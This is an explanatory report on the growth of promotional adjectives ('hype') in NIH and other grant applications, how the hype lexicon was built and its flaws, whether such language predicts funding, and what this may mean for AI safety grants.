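# Promotional language in grant applications: what it shows about funders and what it predicts for AI safety grants

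## How grants are applied for and judged, and why the wording matters

A research grant is money that a government agency, charity or foundation gives a researcher for a specific project over a set number of years. The work has not happened yet when the researcher applies, so the people who decide have to judge it from a written description by the person who wants the money.

These descriptions have become more promotional. Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype)*, looked at abstracts from successful applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research. The share containing at least one promotional adjective rose from 72% in 1985 to 97% in 2020. If applicants write this way because it wins money, their wording is evidence about funders. It might also help predict how applicants write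 in AI safety, where nobody seems to have counted promotional words yet. Researchers in that field ask for money to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, and most of them have to say something about how large the danger is.

### From application to decision

A funder first publishes a funding call, which invites applications and sets out topics and criteria. An applicant to NIH submits an abstract, a research strategy (why the question matters, what is new, and how the work will proceed), short biographies of the team, resources pages describing the laboratories and equipment, and a budget. According to *Scoring & Summary Statements*, a guide from NIAID (the NIH institute for allergy and infectious diseases), reviewers judge importance, novelty and method mainly from the research strategy, and the team from the biographies and resources pages.

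Grant applications vary in length. The European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's funder of basic research, takes five pages on the idea and seven on the methods, according to ICTP's *ERC publishes Work Programme 2027*, a mailing-list notice. For the 2025 AI safety call in its *Request for Proposals*, Open Philanthropy first asked applicants for 300 words, and staff then invited those who interested them to send research plans, a timeline and a budget. A 300-word application has little room for evidence, so its wording probably matters more than that of a twelve-page proposal.

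At NIH, a panel of scientists reads the applications. At least three of them study each one closely, write critiques and give a preliminary score from 1 (best) to 9. Under NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework*, in force since January 2025, they judge how important the research is, how rigorous and feasible the methods are, and whether the team and its institution have what the project needs. They give the first two a number and mark the third only as sufficient or not. Reviewers then weigh all this as they see fit to reach an overall score, and NIAID tells applicants that very high significance can earn an outstanding score even when reviewers like the rest less. Wording therefore matters, because an applicant can use stronger adjectives in the paragraph on importance without the money and months of planning that a better control group requires.

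The panel normally discusses roughly the better half of its applications. Every member then scores each of these, including members not assigned to it, and NIH multiplies the average by ten, so an average of 1.3 becomes a final score of 13. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) put the number of applications under review for a single round at more than 35,000 and cut the share that panels discuss to 30–35%. Applications in the middle third can still be funded, but without discussion and largely on the critiques of three readers.

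After the scientific review, agency staff weigh the scores against the institute's priorities and draw up a funding plan, an advisory council makes recommendations, and the institute's director decides. About half of the NIH institutes used to set a payline, a cutoff score within which they would normally fund an application. NIH ended that practice from January 2026 and told institutes to consider scores alongside priorities, budgets and the geographic spread of funding (NIH, 2025). Wording that fits an institute's priorities can therefore plausibly help an applicant after the scientific review as well as during it.

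In August 2026 the agency went further and proposed to stop releasing the overall score. Under NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026), applicants would still get the written critiques, but instead of a score they would learn only whether they were "most competitive" (the top quarter), "competitive" (the next quarter) or "not discussed". This would make it harder for a researcher who rewrites an application to tell whether reviewers preferred the new version.

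None of this establishes that promotional words such as "groundbreaking" influence reviewers. NIAID does warn that presentation can decide whether an application succeeds and that the writing influences reviewers, but its advice is about clarity, typing errors and inconsistencies.

### Why small advantages count

Good Science Project's *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates* defines the success rate as the number of applications funded in a year divided by the number reviewed. For NIH research project grants, this rate fell from 21.3% in 2023 to 18.5% in 2024 and 13.0% in 2025, according to NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026). In 2025, NIH made 8,161 awards from 62,592 applications. Researchers submitted 12.9% more applications than the year before, while awards fell by a fifth, probably in part because NIH was paying for more grants several years in advance.

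Competition is even harsher in Europe. The ERC selected 421 of 4,807 proposals (8.8%) for its Starting Grants, which go to early-career researchers (ERC 2026). For the next round, ERR News' *Estonia mulls additional support as competition for EU research grants intensifies* reported 7,710 applications and, on the preliminary budget, money for about 373, which would be just under 5%. Wider eligibility rules explain some of the rise. Mari Moora, a former ERC panel member, also blames AI, and thinks language models largely wrote many of the applications she recently reviewed. If she is right, some of the wording in new applications reflects how language models write and is little evidence of what applicants have learned about the funder.

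A small advantage matters more when success rates are low. Suppose a change of wording raised an applicant's chance by a hypothetical two percentage points. That would be a relative gain of about 9% at NIH's 2023 rate and about 15% at its 2025 rate. The true effect could be zero or negative. NIH also concedes in its August 2026 proposal that review scores have "imperfect discriminative ability", meaning that they do not cleanly separate good applications from slightly better ones. When reviewers cannot tell two projects apart on the science, something else has to decide between them, and that could be the writing.

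### Promotion, tailoring and risk estimates

Promotional language, or hype, praises or dramatises research in words that an editor could remove or replace with neutral ones without changing the information. Millar and colleagues applied this test to adjectives. One of their examples is an abstract in which the development of "novel" agents is of "crucial" importance. Without these adjectives, the reader would still know what the applicant wants to develop and that the applicant thinks it is important.

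This report focuses on two kinds of promotional language. Problem language stresses how grave or urgent a problem is, with words such as "dire" or "unmet". Promise language stresses how good the proposed work or its results will be, with words such as "novel" or "transformative". Some promotional language, such as praise of the applicants, is neither.

Applicants can also make a case without relying on promotional words. One way is tailoring, or strategic framing, which means choosing claims, emphasis, labels or topics to suit a particular funder or reviewer. Another is to give a risk estimate, which is a stated probability that AI will cause a specified catastrophe within a specified period.

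| Manner | The sentence |
|---|---|
| Neutral | We will test a monitor that flags forbidden actions by AI systems. |
| Promotional, about the team | Our renowned and talented team will test a monitor that flags forbidden actions by AI systems. |
| Problem language | To meet a dire and unmet need, we will test a monitor that flags forbidden actions by AI systems. |
| Promise language | We will test a novel, powerful and transformative monitor that flags forbidden actions by AI systems. |
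| Tailored to a defence funder | We will test a monitor that flags security breaches by AI systems on military networks. |
| With a risk estimate | We put the chance that AI systems acting against orders kill over a billion people by 2050 at 3%, and will test a monitor that flags forbidden actions. |

An editor could turn the promotional sentences back into the neutral one by deleting words. But the tailored sentence describes a somewhat different project, and the risk estimate adds a claim about the world that may be false or poorly supported. Hype and exaggeration can occur together or separately, so a program that counts adjectives will miss an applicant who writes 30% while privately believing 3%, and will count "dire" against an applicant whose problem really is dire.

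Applicants can tailor a proposal's wording without changing the research. Boris Tezak, a biologist at Wesleyan University, studies how temperature determines sex in reptiles, so his proposals naturally contain "sex" and "climate change". The Wesleyan Argus' *Trump Administration Continues to Delay “DEI” Research Grants, STEM Professors Talk Impacts* (2026) reported that he has had to alter his terminology because US agencies may now flag and deny proposals over terms such as "climate change". Someone who compared his old and new proposals could guess what the funder had begun to penalise, though the article makes the reason clearer.

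### What else could explain the wording

Usually nobody records why applicants chose their wording, so researchers have to infer the reason from the text alone. Applicants read the funding call, see which colleagues get money, receive critiques, revise and apply again. Over time they should drift towards whatever raises their chances. If they do, a researcher could infer the funder's incentives from the applications. A funder incentive here means the change in an applicant's chance or amount of funding that results from changing what the application says.

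The inference assumes that funders reward promotional wording, which is only one of at least four competing readings. Some funders come close to requesting such wording. According to the University of Oxford's *ERC Starting Grants 2026-27*, applicants for an ERC Starting Grant must demonstrate the "ground-breaking nature, ambition, and feasibility" of their proposal, and it is hard to show that a project is ground-breaking without saying so.

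Scientists who use promotional language may be more likely to apply for grants, or more likely to win them for reasons unrelated to their wording. For example, confident scientists might write boldly and also run better laboratories. This selection effect can make promotional language common in funded applications even if no one changed their wording to please reviewers.

Applicants may also copy one another. A young researcher might borrow a colleague's successful application and reuse its vocabulary, whether or not it is useful. Millar and colleagues also point to semantic bleaching, in which a strong word weakens through overuse, until "novel" means little more than "new". Such habits could continue after any reward that started them has gone.

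Applicants may also believe what they write. Some studies today are enormous by the standards of 1985, and a scientist who has spent ten years on a disease may find its toll devastating. Sincere wording can still be inaccurate, but it isn't evidence about the funder, because a sincere applicant would write the same way to anyone.

These explanations can all be true at once, and we cannot distinguish between them using funded abstracts alone. Millar and colleagues say they cannot tell whether hype influences funding decisions because they had no access to rejected applications.

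### Grants for AI safety

Technical AI safety research studies whether AI systems will pursue goals that nobody gave them, hide dangerous abilities or escape human control, and develops methods to prevent this. Its largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has worked on AI safety since 2015. In its 2025 call for technical research, it planned to spend about $40 million over five months, mostly in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money that comes largely from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations from many people and makes smaller grants, often to individuals. Governments also fund this research, including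 Britain's through the AI Security Institute and America's through the National Science Foundation.

Unlike applicants in medicine, applicants in AI safety cannot take the danger they study for granted, because it is in dispute. A reviewer who doubts an applicant's claim that pancreatic cancer is devastating can look up how many people die of it, and the open questions concern the proposed treatment. Informed people disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and some think the worry is misplaced. Even Open Philanthropy, in a call written to attract researchers to the subject, described this kind of misalignment as speculative and the reasons to expect it as "plausible (but not conclusive)".

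So a sentence about the size of the problem is part of the argument in an AI safety application, while in a cancer application it mostly restates something settled. Adjective lists built for medicine would also produce false positives here. Millar and colleagues' list includes "transformative", but "transformative AI" in Open Philanthropy's call names a kind of technology, so cutting the word would change the meaning.

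The funder also can't easily check the claim afterwards. Coefficient Giving says that formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants is less illuminating when the goal is hard to measure, such as lowering the chance of a bioterrorism catastrophe, and that its staff then rely more on intermediate goals and qualitative comparison. The same presumably holds for AI. If an applicant doubles a risk estimate, events are therefore unlikely to reveal the exaggeration before the grant ends. But the people who read the application work on AI risk and have their own estimates, so an inflated figure could look naive to them, and an applicant might do better to give no figure.

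## How promotional language was measured and how much it grew

Most of what researchers know about hype in grant applications depends on a word list that Millar and colleagues published in 2022. Others have reused the list, so its faults also affect their results.

### Building the hype lexicon

The team downloaded about 2.17 million records of projects that NIH and related agencies funded from 1985 to 2020. After removing duplicates and records without an abstract, they had 901,717 abstracts containing 355.8 million words. They looked only at adjectives, because people mostly use adjectives to evaluate things and because software can pick them out reliably.

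They then compared how often each adjective occurred in 1985 and 2020, using words per million (wpm) to allow for the different amounts of text in the two years. They found 1,888 adjectives that had become significantly more or less common. Millar, a linguist, and Budgell, a biomedical researcher, separately removed technical terms and others that clearly weren't promotional. For each remaining adjective, they read sentences from 2020 containing it. They read every sentence if there were fewer than 100, and otherwise a third of them or at least 500.

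Millar and colleagues tried removing the adjective from each sentence or replacing it with a neutral one. One applicant wrote that "there is a dire need for effective interventions that can promote weight loss maintenance". Without "dire", the sentence still says the need exists. "Effective" is also on their list of hype words, and it can be removed too, since an intervention that promotes weight loss maintenance is already effective. Other cases are less clear. Another applicant promised "accurate" detection of ceramides, a family of fatty molecules. The researchers treat the word as hype, but a reader could reasonably take it as a claim about measurement error.

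An adjective entered the hype lexicon if the coders judged more than 30% of its uses promotional. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.82, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled disagreements by discussion and sorted the final 139 words into eight categories.

| Category | Words | What they usually promote | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 20 | The need for the research | crucial, key, urgent |
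| Novelty | 11 | Its originality | novel, innovative, unprecedented |
| Rigour | 15 | The care and quality of the methods | robust, rigorous, sophisticated |
| Scale | 28 | Its size, breadth or rank | vast, comprehensive, interdisciplinary |
| Utility | 26 | The usefulness of methods and results | transformative, scalable, effective |
| Quality | 19 | The researchers and their institution | renowned, talented, stellar |
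| Attitude | 10 | The applicants' own feelings | exciting, remarkable, intriguing |
| Problem | 10 | The gravity of the problem | dire, unmet, devastating |

### What the lexicon miscounts

The coders judged words in sentences, and a computer then counted every use of the listed words in every abstract. The count for "novel" therefore includes neutral uses, which can be up to 70% of the total under the 30% rule.

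In *Hype or not?*, Batalo, Shimomoto and Millar (2025) measured how often the eleven novelty words were used as hype. They drew 50 sentences per word from NIH abstracts of 2016–2020 and had three people judge each use under stricter written rules. Under these rules, "we developed innovative technologies" is hype, while "the study is innovative because no previous research..." is not, since the applicant gives a reason. The annotators judged only 36% of uses of "novel" and 34% of uses of "first" to be hype, compared with 82% for "innovative" and 100% for "groundbreaking".

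"Novel" and "first" would both still pass the 30% threshold. But the use of "novel" rose more than that of any other word in the lexicon, by 1,054 wpm. If only 36% of those extra uses were promotional, counting only those would reduce the rise to about 380 wpm.

Even with written rules, people often disagreed. The three annotators initially split on 119 of the 550 sentences, with pairwise kappas between 0.60 and 0.78. They resolved 106 of these disagreements by discussion and dropped the other 13 sentences. A fourth researcher, who had not seen the rules, then classified a fifth of the sentences and matched the agreed answer 82% of the time, only nine percentage points better than answering "hype" every time.

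In PLOS's *Bad and Good(-ish) News on the Abstract Spin Cycle*, a co-author of reporting guidelines for abstracts also expects many of the word choices to be controversial, and mentions "diverse", "interdisciplinary", "reproducible" and "systematic". This seems right, because deleting "interdisciplinary" would remove the fact that a project spans more than one discipline.

Millar and colleagues considered only words whose frequency had changed. They mark "excellent" as hype in one of their sample sentences ("an excellent track record"), but it isn't among their 139 words, presumably because applicants used it about as often in 2020 as in 1985. Leaving out words whose use held steady makes the percentage growth of promotional language look larger than it was. The coders also read only sentences from 2020, so they could not have identified a promotional word that was popular in 1985 but had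 since fallen out of use.

The upward trend probably isn't an artefact of how Millar and colleagues chose their words, though their choice may explain part of its size. According to the same PLOS post, Christiaan Vinkers and colleagues searched the abstracts of medical papers for 25 positive words chosen in advance, such as "amazing" and "spectacular". The share of abstracts with such words rose from 2% in 1974–1980 to 18% in 2014. Ten of the 25 words are also in the hype lexicon.

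Counting adjectives also misses a lot of promotion. One applicant in the NIH records offered "a revolutionary innovation" that "will be a game-changer", but only "revolutionary" is in the lexicon. The count doesn't measure confidence either. Millar and colleagues describe a separate analysis of NIH applications in which words like "possibly" and "perhaps" became rarer over the same period, while verbs like "demonstrate" and "establish" became more common.

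### What the 1,378% figure means

The best-known result is that 130 of the 139 words became more common, by an average of 1,378%. Wilcox reported this in The Scientist, in *Major, Groundbreaking Increase in Hype in Grant Applications*. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Promotional "hype" language has increased substantially in NIH grant applications* wrongly applied this average to the total, describing a rise of 7,690 words per million as "a nearly 1400% increase". An increase that large would make promotional words almost fifteen times as common as in 1985.

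Millar and colleagues calculated the percentage change for each word and then took the unweighted average, so a rare word counts as much as a common one. If one word rises from 1,000 to 2,000 wpm and another from 1 to 30, the increases are 100% and 2,900%. The average increase is 1,500%, although the combined frequency of the two words has only about doubled.

A few words with very large increases also raised the average in the real data. "Sustainable" occurred once in 1985 and rose by 25,157%, which alone adds 194 percentage points to the average. Together with "actionable", "scalable", "transformative", "transdisciplinary" and "impactful", it accounts for 43% of the headline figure. Without these six words, the average would be about 830%. The increases varied widely, with a standard deviation of 3,132%, more than twice the average. Nineteen of the words were absent in 1985, so the team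 measured their growth from the first year each appeared. Each was presumably very rare then, which would also inflate the average.

The absolute numbers are more informative. Per million words, the 130 rising words gained 7,690 uses and the nine falling ones lost 686, for a net rise of about 7,000. Abstracts averaged about 395 words over the whole period, so the net rise equals nearly three more promotional adjectives per abstract.

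The total frequency of promotional words less than tripled from its 1985 level. Importance words rose by 1,342 wpm, or 50%, so they started at about 2,700 wpm. Novelty words rose by 1,790 wpm, or 207%, from about 870 wpm. These two categories alone therefore made up roughly 3,550 wpm in 1985, and the total rose by 7,000 wpm from a base at least that large.

That is still a big change in how applicants write, particularly as adjectives made up 10.4% of the text in both years. Promotional adjectives displaced others, and their net rise equals about 7% of all adjectives. Some of the change came from applicants replacing milder promotional words with stronger ones. "Important" fell by 147 wpm and "major" by 261, while "critical" rose by 555 and "key" by 461.

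The share of abstracts with at least one promotional adjective rose from 72% to 97%. Unlike the words-per-million figures, this share can rise just because abstracts get longer, since a longer abstract has more chances to include one. If 28% of abstracts contain no such word and every abstract doubles in length, with promotional adjectives just as frequent, only about 8% (0.28 × 0.28) will still contain none. The share would then rise from 72% to about 92% without anyone writing more promotionally. Millar and colleagues don't give lengths for single years in their article, so it's unclear how much of the rise comes from longer abstracts.

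These numbers all come from successful applications, so a selection effect could account for some of the growth. Qiu and colleagues also examined rejected applications in *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success*. The numbers also cover only the abstracts, which NIH publishes, while reviewers judge applications mostly on the research strategy. Applicants may well write differently for the public than for a panel of specialists.

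### Promise and problem language

Novelty words, which are promise language, grew faster than importance words in both absolute and percentage terms. "Novel" alone accounted for 59% of the rise in novelty words, and by 2020 it appeared in 36% of abstracts.

There is less evidence on problem language. The problem category has ten words: alarming, daunting, desperate, devastating, dire, dismal, elusive, stark, unanswered and unmet. Millar and colleagues report that the importance and novelty categories had the largest absolute increases, so the ten problem words together must have gained less than 1,342 words per million.

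The word counts don't show whether applicants mostly talked up the solution rather than the problem, because the importance category includes language about both. "Urgent" and "imperative" usually describe the problem, while "critical" can describe either a shortage of treatments or a step in the applicant's own plan. In "urgent unmet need", the lexicon counts "urgent" under importance and "unmet" under problem. Applicants can also stress a problem's seriousness with nouns like "crisis" and "epidemic", or with a death toll, none of which the lexicon counts. So the growth of promise language is well documented, but problem language could have grown anywhere from slightly to substantially.

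### The same words in published papers

Promotional language also became more common in papers from funded research, which suggests that applicants may not use it only to win grants. Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2023), in *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications*, counted the same 139 words in 2,394,480 abstracts of papers from NIH-funded research. Between 1985 and 2020, 133 of the words became more common, by a total of 5,335 words per million, and six became less common, by a total of 137. These abstracts are about half as long as the ones in applications, so the net rise is roughly one extra promotional adjective per abstract.

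The trends in papers resemble those in applications. For each word, the team compared yearly frequencies in the two sets of texts using Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently the word moved in the same direction in both sets across every pair of years. It is 1 if the sets always agree and −1 if they never do. The average across the 139 words was 0.64, and 61 words scored above 0.7. Eight of the ten problem words scored above 0.6, with "elusive" the highest. In papers, "unmet" rose by 12,126%, but this was an increase of only 23 wpm.

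Millar and colleagues suggest that grant writing partly shapes the tone of papers. Researchers spend weeks drafting an application, and it is convenient to reuse the wording when they later write up the results. This is plausible, but the correlations are weak evidence for it. Any two things that both rise for 35 years will correlate, whatever the cause, and comparing applications and papers from the same year cannot show which changed first. The word "important" doesn't fit the explanation either, because it became rarer in applications but rose by 414 wpm in papers. The lexicon also works less well outside grant applications. For example, "significant" usually means "important" in an application but mostly refers to statistical significance in a paper.

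The rise extends well beyond medicine. Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025), in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, applied the hype lexicon to the abstracts of 17 million journal articles from 2000 to 2024 and found growth in all 23 fields examined, including philosophy, history and art. NIH pays for little research in those fields, so its grant process can hardly be the main cause there. Competition for journal space or a general drift in academic English could have led authors to use more promotional language, and either could have affected grant applications as well.

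### Other funders and the effect of language models

Nobody seems to have repeated the NIH count at another funder. The closest study, *LLM Signals in Funded Grants* (Naser, 2026), covers 221,425 funded abstracts from NIH, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, between late 2017 and mid-2026. Naser counted 68 words and phrases that large language models overuse, a different list from the hype lexicon. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, their frequency rose by 27% at NIH, 52% at NSF and 54% at UKRI. The abstracts did not get noticeably longer, so length can't explain the increase.

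Language models can't explain the growth that Millar and colleagues found up to 2020, but they make later counts harder to interpret because they seem prone to promotional words. Cunningham and colleagues found that hype in journal abstracts grew faster from 2023. In the four fields they examined more closely, abstracts with the strongest signs of AI writing contained about 30% more hype words than those with the weakest. Part of that gap may be circular, because "groundbreaking" is both in the hype lexicon and among their ten strongest signs of AI text. They also found that computer science now uses more hype words than any other field, although the lexicon includes "efficient" and "robust", which have technical meanings in computer science.

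Researchers can detect AI writing without relying on hype words. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026) estimates how heavily applicants to NSF and NIH used language models. When its authors deleted all 139 promotional words and reran the analysis, the new estimates correlated with the old ones at 0.95 to 0.97. In principle, a researcher could therefore estimate AI use from the rest of the text and check whether hype has grown among applicants who seem to write without AI.

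Such estimates may not stay reliable for long. Naser found that the telltale words have become rarer at NSF and UKRI since a peak in 2024–2025, while they were still becoming more common at NIH. Newer models may use fewer of them, or applicants may have learned to edit them out. The apparent decline may also be due to incomplete data for the latest quarters.

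## Whether promotional language wins grants

Funders seldom release rejected proposals, but a group at Northwestern University obtained both funded and rejected ones and published two studies of them in 2024. They found that proposals with more promotional words were funded more often, but the difference is small, and nobody has established that the words caused it.

### Two studies with overlapping data

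*Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science* (Peng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 16,730 grant proposals. Of these, 13,520 went to the Novo Nordisk Foundation between 2015 and 2022. The foundation is a Danish charity and one of the world's largest private funders of science. Faculty at a single American university sent the rest, 2,649 to NIH and 561 to NSF.

The researchers calculated what percentage of the words in each proposal's full text were in the hype lexicon. The typical figure was about 1%, or one promotional word every four sentences. Applicants used more promotional words in the first and last 500 words, about one every three sentences.

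They then used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of success change with the percentage of promotional words among otherwise similar applicants. For the Danish proposals, they controlled for the applicant's age, gender, publications, citations, and previous applications and grants, and for the proposal's length, readability and cost. They also controlled for the year, programme area and type of grant. These controls address some alternative explanations, such as famous scientists writing more boldly, or programmes with higher success rates also receiving proposals with more words like "innovative".

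*Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (Qiu et al., 2024) reports a similar analysis of biomedical proposals only. It covers 9,096 proposals submitted to the Novo Nordisk Foundation and 2,439 that Northwestern faculty sent to NIH between 2007 and 2019.

The two studies are not independent. The same four people wrote both, with one new colleague on the second. The Danish proposals cover the same eight years, and most of the NIH proposals are probably the same too, since Northwestern's ethics board approved both projects. Henrik Barslund Fosse, who co-wrote both studies, works for the Novo Nordisk Foundation. The evidence comes from one foundation and one American university, and applicants from a less prestigious university might gain either more or less from promotional language.

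### How large the difference is

Qiu and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.47 for the Novo Nordisk Foundation (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 1.71) and 1.51 for NIH (1.10 to 2.11). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The foundation funded 17.4% of the proposals, which gives odds of 0.21. With an odds ratio of 1.47, a proposal whose share of promotional words was one percentage point higher would have odds of 0.31, or a 23.6% chance of being funded.

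The odds of funding are 1.47 times as high with each additional percentage point of promotional language, but a whole point is a large increase. It would double the promotional language in an average proposal, and the standard deviation across proposals is only about 0.4 points. A more realistic comparison is between an average proposal and one that is one standard deviation more promotional. The more promotional proposal has odds about 1.17 times as high (1.47^0.4), which gives it a 19.7% chance of funding instead of 17.4%.

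The table repeats this calculation for each sample, using the same standard deviation of 0.4 points. The odds ratios in the last two rows come from the regression coefficients that Peng and colleagues report.

| Sample | Odds ratio per percentage point | Average chance | Chance with 0.4 points more | Extra promotional words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk Foundation, biomedical | 1.47 | 17.4% | 19.7% | 11 |
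| NIH, biomedical | 1.51 | 19.7% | 22.4% | 34 |
| Novo Nordisk Foundation, all | 1.46 | 16.8% | 19.0% | 11 |
| NIH and NSF together | 1.34 | 24.0% | 26.2% | 37 |

All four differences are between two and three percentage points, and they are uncertain, particularly for the American proposals. The confidence interval is 18.7% to 20.7% for the 19.7% in the first row, and 20.3% to 24.9% for the 22.4% in the second.

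The difference looks even smaller in the raw averages. At NIH, promotional words made up 0.93% of funded proposals and 0.89% of rejected ones, a difference of three or four words in a proposal of average length (8,452 words). The Danish averages were 1.02% and 0.98%, a difference of about one word in a proposal of 2,805 words. If the percentages follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen funded proposal would have a higher share of promotional words than a randomly chosen rejected one about 53% of the time.

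Peng and colleagues also describe promotional language as nearly doubling the chance of funding, from 11% to 21% at the Novo Nordisk Foundation. These figures compare the two ends of the observed range of promotional language. By their own coefficient, the share of promotional words must rise by about two percentage points, or five standard deviations, to produce that increase. In a typical Danish proposal, that is the difference between almost no promotional words and nearly 60. In a preprint, they wrote that the chance can more than double "at the limit of our data", but the published discussion omits this qualification.

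Some of the confusion comes from mixing up odds and chances. Kellogg Insight, the magazine of Northwestern's business school, reported in *Unique. Revolutionary. Fundamental. A Little Hype Can Help Scientists Win Grants* (2024) that going from 1% to 2% promotional words increased the "likelihood" of funding by 46%. That is the increase in the odds; the estimated chance rises from 14.8% to about 20%, an increase of roughly 36%. Qiu and colleagues write that the odds can rise by more than 50% across the range of proposals, but their 53% is the increase in the chance, from 14% in the least promotional twentieth of proposals to 22% in the most promotional.

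Peng and colleagues estimate that a Danish proposal with the median amount of promotional language has a 14.8% chance of being funded, two points below the foundation's average success rate, and that a proposal needs 1.4 to 2 times as much to beat the average. This result could also mislead applicants. A normal amount of hype is unlikely to be such a handicap, given how similar the funded and rejected proposals are. The 14.8% probably describes an applicant who is average in every respect. When most applicants fail, a minority with very strong records can raise the overall success rate above what an average applicant should expect.

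An applicant's record matters far more than their promotional language. In Qiu and colleagues' regression on the Danish proposals, having already won grants from the foundation more than doubled the odds of funding. To match this, an applicant without such grants would need to raise the share of promotional words in their proposal by about two percentage points.

Even a small effect could give applicants a strong reason to write promotionally, because adding adjectives takes little effort. The average Danish applicant asked for about 4.3 million kroner, or roughly $630,000. If promotional words caused the difference, adding eleven of them would raise that applicant's expected funding by nearly $15,000.

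### Do the words cause the funding?

Controlling for the applicant's record doesn't weaken the association, which is one reason to take it seriously. In the Danish data, the odds ratio was 1.32 before Qiu and colleagues added controls and 1.46 in the full model. This makes sense, because younger applicants use more promotional words and usually have fewer publications and grants. Comparing applicants with similar records removes this disadvantage.

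But the researchers had no direct measure of how good the ideas were, so they could not control for that directly. The selection effect therefore remains possible. Scientists with better ideas may also write more boldly, in which case promotional proposals would do better even if reviewers ignored the promotional language.

Peng and colleagues tried to measure novelty, which is one part of quality. They gave a proposal a higher score if its reference list contained more pairs of journals that scientists rarely cite together. Each extra percentage point of promotional words went with 1.4 more points of novelty (confidence interval 0.9 to 1.9).

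Brian Uzzi, the senior author, concludes in Kellogg Insight that scientists use promotional language judiciously, in a way that reflects how innovative their work is. The link is weaker than the article suggests. Its claim that proposals with 2% promotional words are 54% more innovative than average compares a predicted score of 12.3 with the median of 7.99. By the same method, a proposal with an ordinary 1% scores 11.0, so doubling the promotional language raises the predicted score by only 12%.

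Novelty scores had no detectable relationship with funding. If reviewers don't reward novelty as this score measures it, then greater novelty can't explain why promotional proposals win. Qiu and colleagues nevertheless suggest that promotional language reflects a proposal's innovativeness and can help innovative ideas get funded. That might be true if reviewers fail to notice novelty until the applicant points it out. To support that explanation, one would want evidence that promotional words help novel proposals more than conventional ones, but neither article reports such a comparison.

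The score is also crude, because a proposal can test a brilliant new idea while citing the same journals as everyone else, and a muddled one can cite an unusual mixture. So the results don't rule out that promotional applicants have better ideas, and that reviewers notice merits that aren't reflected in the reference list.

Among funded Danish projects, those with more promotional proposals led to papers in journals whose articles get more citations. Peng and colleagues estimate an average journal impact factor of 6.9 for projects whose proposals had 1% promotional words and 8.6 for those with 2%. These projects may have been better from the start, or the same scientists may also have written their papers more promotionally and journal editors liked it. *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations* reports that promotional wording goes with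 more citations for published papers too. Success after the grant therefore isn't a clean measure of whether the idea was good.

### An experiment without reviewers

Peng and colleagues also ran a computer experiment in which they replaced the promotional words in each proposal with randomly chosen neutral synonyms, so that "a revolutionary innovation" might become "a different innovation". They used SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers, to rate how positive the sentences sounded before and after. Replacing every promotional word lowered the rating for more than 88% of NSF proposals and 92% of NIH proposals.

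This experiment doesn't involve any funding decisions, although Kellogg Insight presents it as a way to show that promotional language could cause the difference in funding. It shows that software trained to recognise positive sentences predictably rates them as less positive after someone removes the positive words. Some replacements also made the writing worse, such as changing "imperative need" to "necessary need", so a reviewer might dislike the edited sentence for reasons unrelated to hype.

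The sentiment ratings are also noisy. To train the model, three people labelled 1,021 sentences from grant abstracts as positive, neutral or negative. Each pair agreed on only 66% to 76% of sentences, with kappas between 0.29 and 0.53.

Another of the team's own checks counts against the idea that promotional words win grants by making a proposal sound positive. Positive sentiment, as measured by SciBERT, predicted funding at the Novo Nordisk Foundation on its own, but when Peng and colleagues put sentiment and promotional words into the same regression, only the promotional words still predicted it. They take this to mean that promotional language is the better predictor, which is fair. But if promotional words worked mainly through positive tone, we would expect sentiment to still predict funding and the words to add little.

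### Which words matter

Reviewers may also be responding to real information that some of the listed words convey. An applicant with partners in five countries has good reason to write "international", and reviewers may be responding more to the partners than to the word. This would appear in the regressions as a benefit of promotional language.

The researchers checked whether their results depended on a few badly chosen words by deleting a random 5% to 20% of the lexicon and repeating the analysis 100 times for each share. The association remained, so a few bad words probably don't explain it. But the test can't rule out that many of the words describe real strengths, because most of those words would remain after every random deletion.

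The main results also treat all 139 words as interchangeable. Qiu and colleagues calculated Cronbach's alpha, which measures how strongly the items on a list correlate, and got 0.57 for the Danish proposals and 0.63 for the NIH ones. Researchers often want at least 0.7 before they treat a list as measuring one thing. So an applicant who writes "novel" a lot doesn't necessarily write "devastating" or "renowned" a lot, and there's little reason to assume all three words affect reviewers in the same way.

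The studies support an association between promotional language in general and winning grants, but we can't assume that it extends to alarming descriptions of the problem. Only ten of the 139 promotional words are in the problem category, so the overall result could easily hold even if problem language made no difference or put reviewers off.

Uzzi told Kellogg Insight "I would say yes" when asked whether scientists seeking support for innovative research should intentionally use more promotional language. That advice goes well beyond the data, because the studies compare people who chose their own words. Those who choose promotional words may differ from other applicants in ways that adding eleven adjectives to a finished proposal wouldn't change. Adding them could help about as much as the table suggests, have no effect, or hurt if reviewers find the result grating. Peng and colleagues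 and Qiu and colleagues both call for causal tests.

### A randomised trial with students

The best way to isolate the effect of wording is to randomly assign readers the same text with or without promotional language. Millar and Budgell did this with journal abstracts in *The Influence of Promotional Language on Evaluations of Biomedical Literature*. An earlier pilot study had suggested that hype might bias how clinicians judge evidence, but it was too small to be conclusive.

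They took four hype-free abstracts from leading spinal care journals and made a second version of each with six promotional phrases, such as "carefully designed" and "convincing evidence". Chiropractic students in at least their second year in Britain, the United States and Canada then rated abstracts out of ten for the rigour and novelty of the research, the competence of the researchers, and how likely the students themselves were to put the findings into practice.

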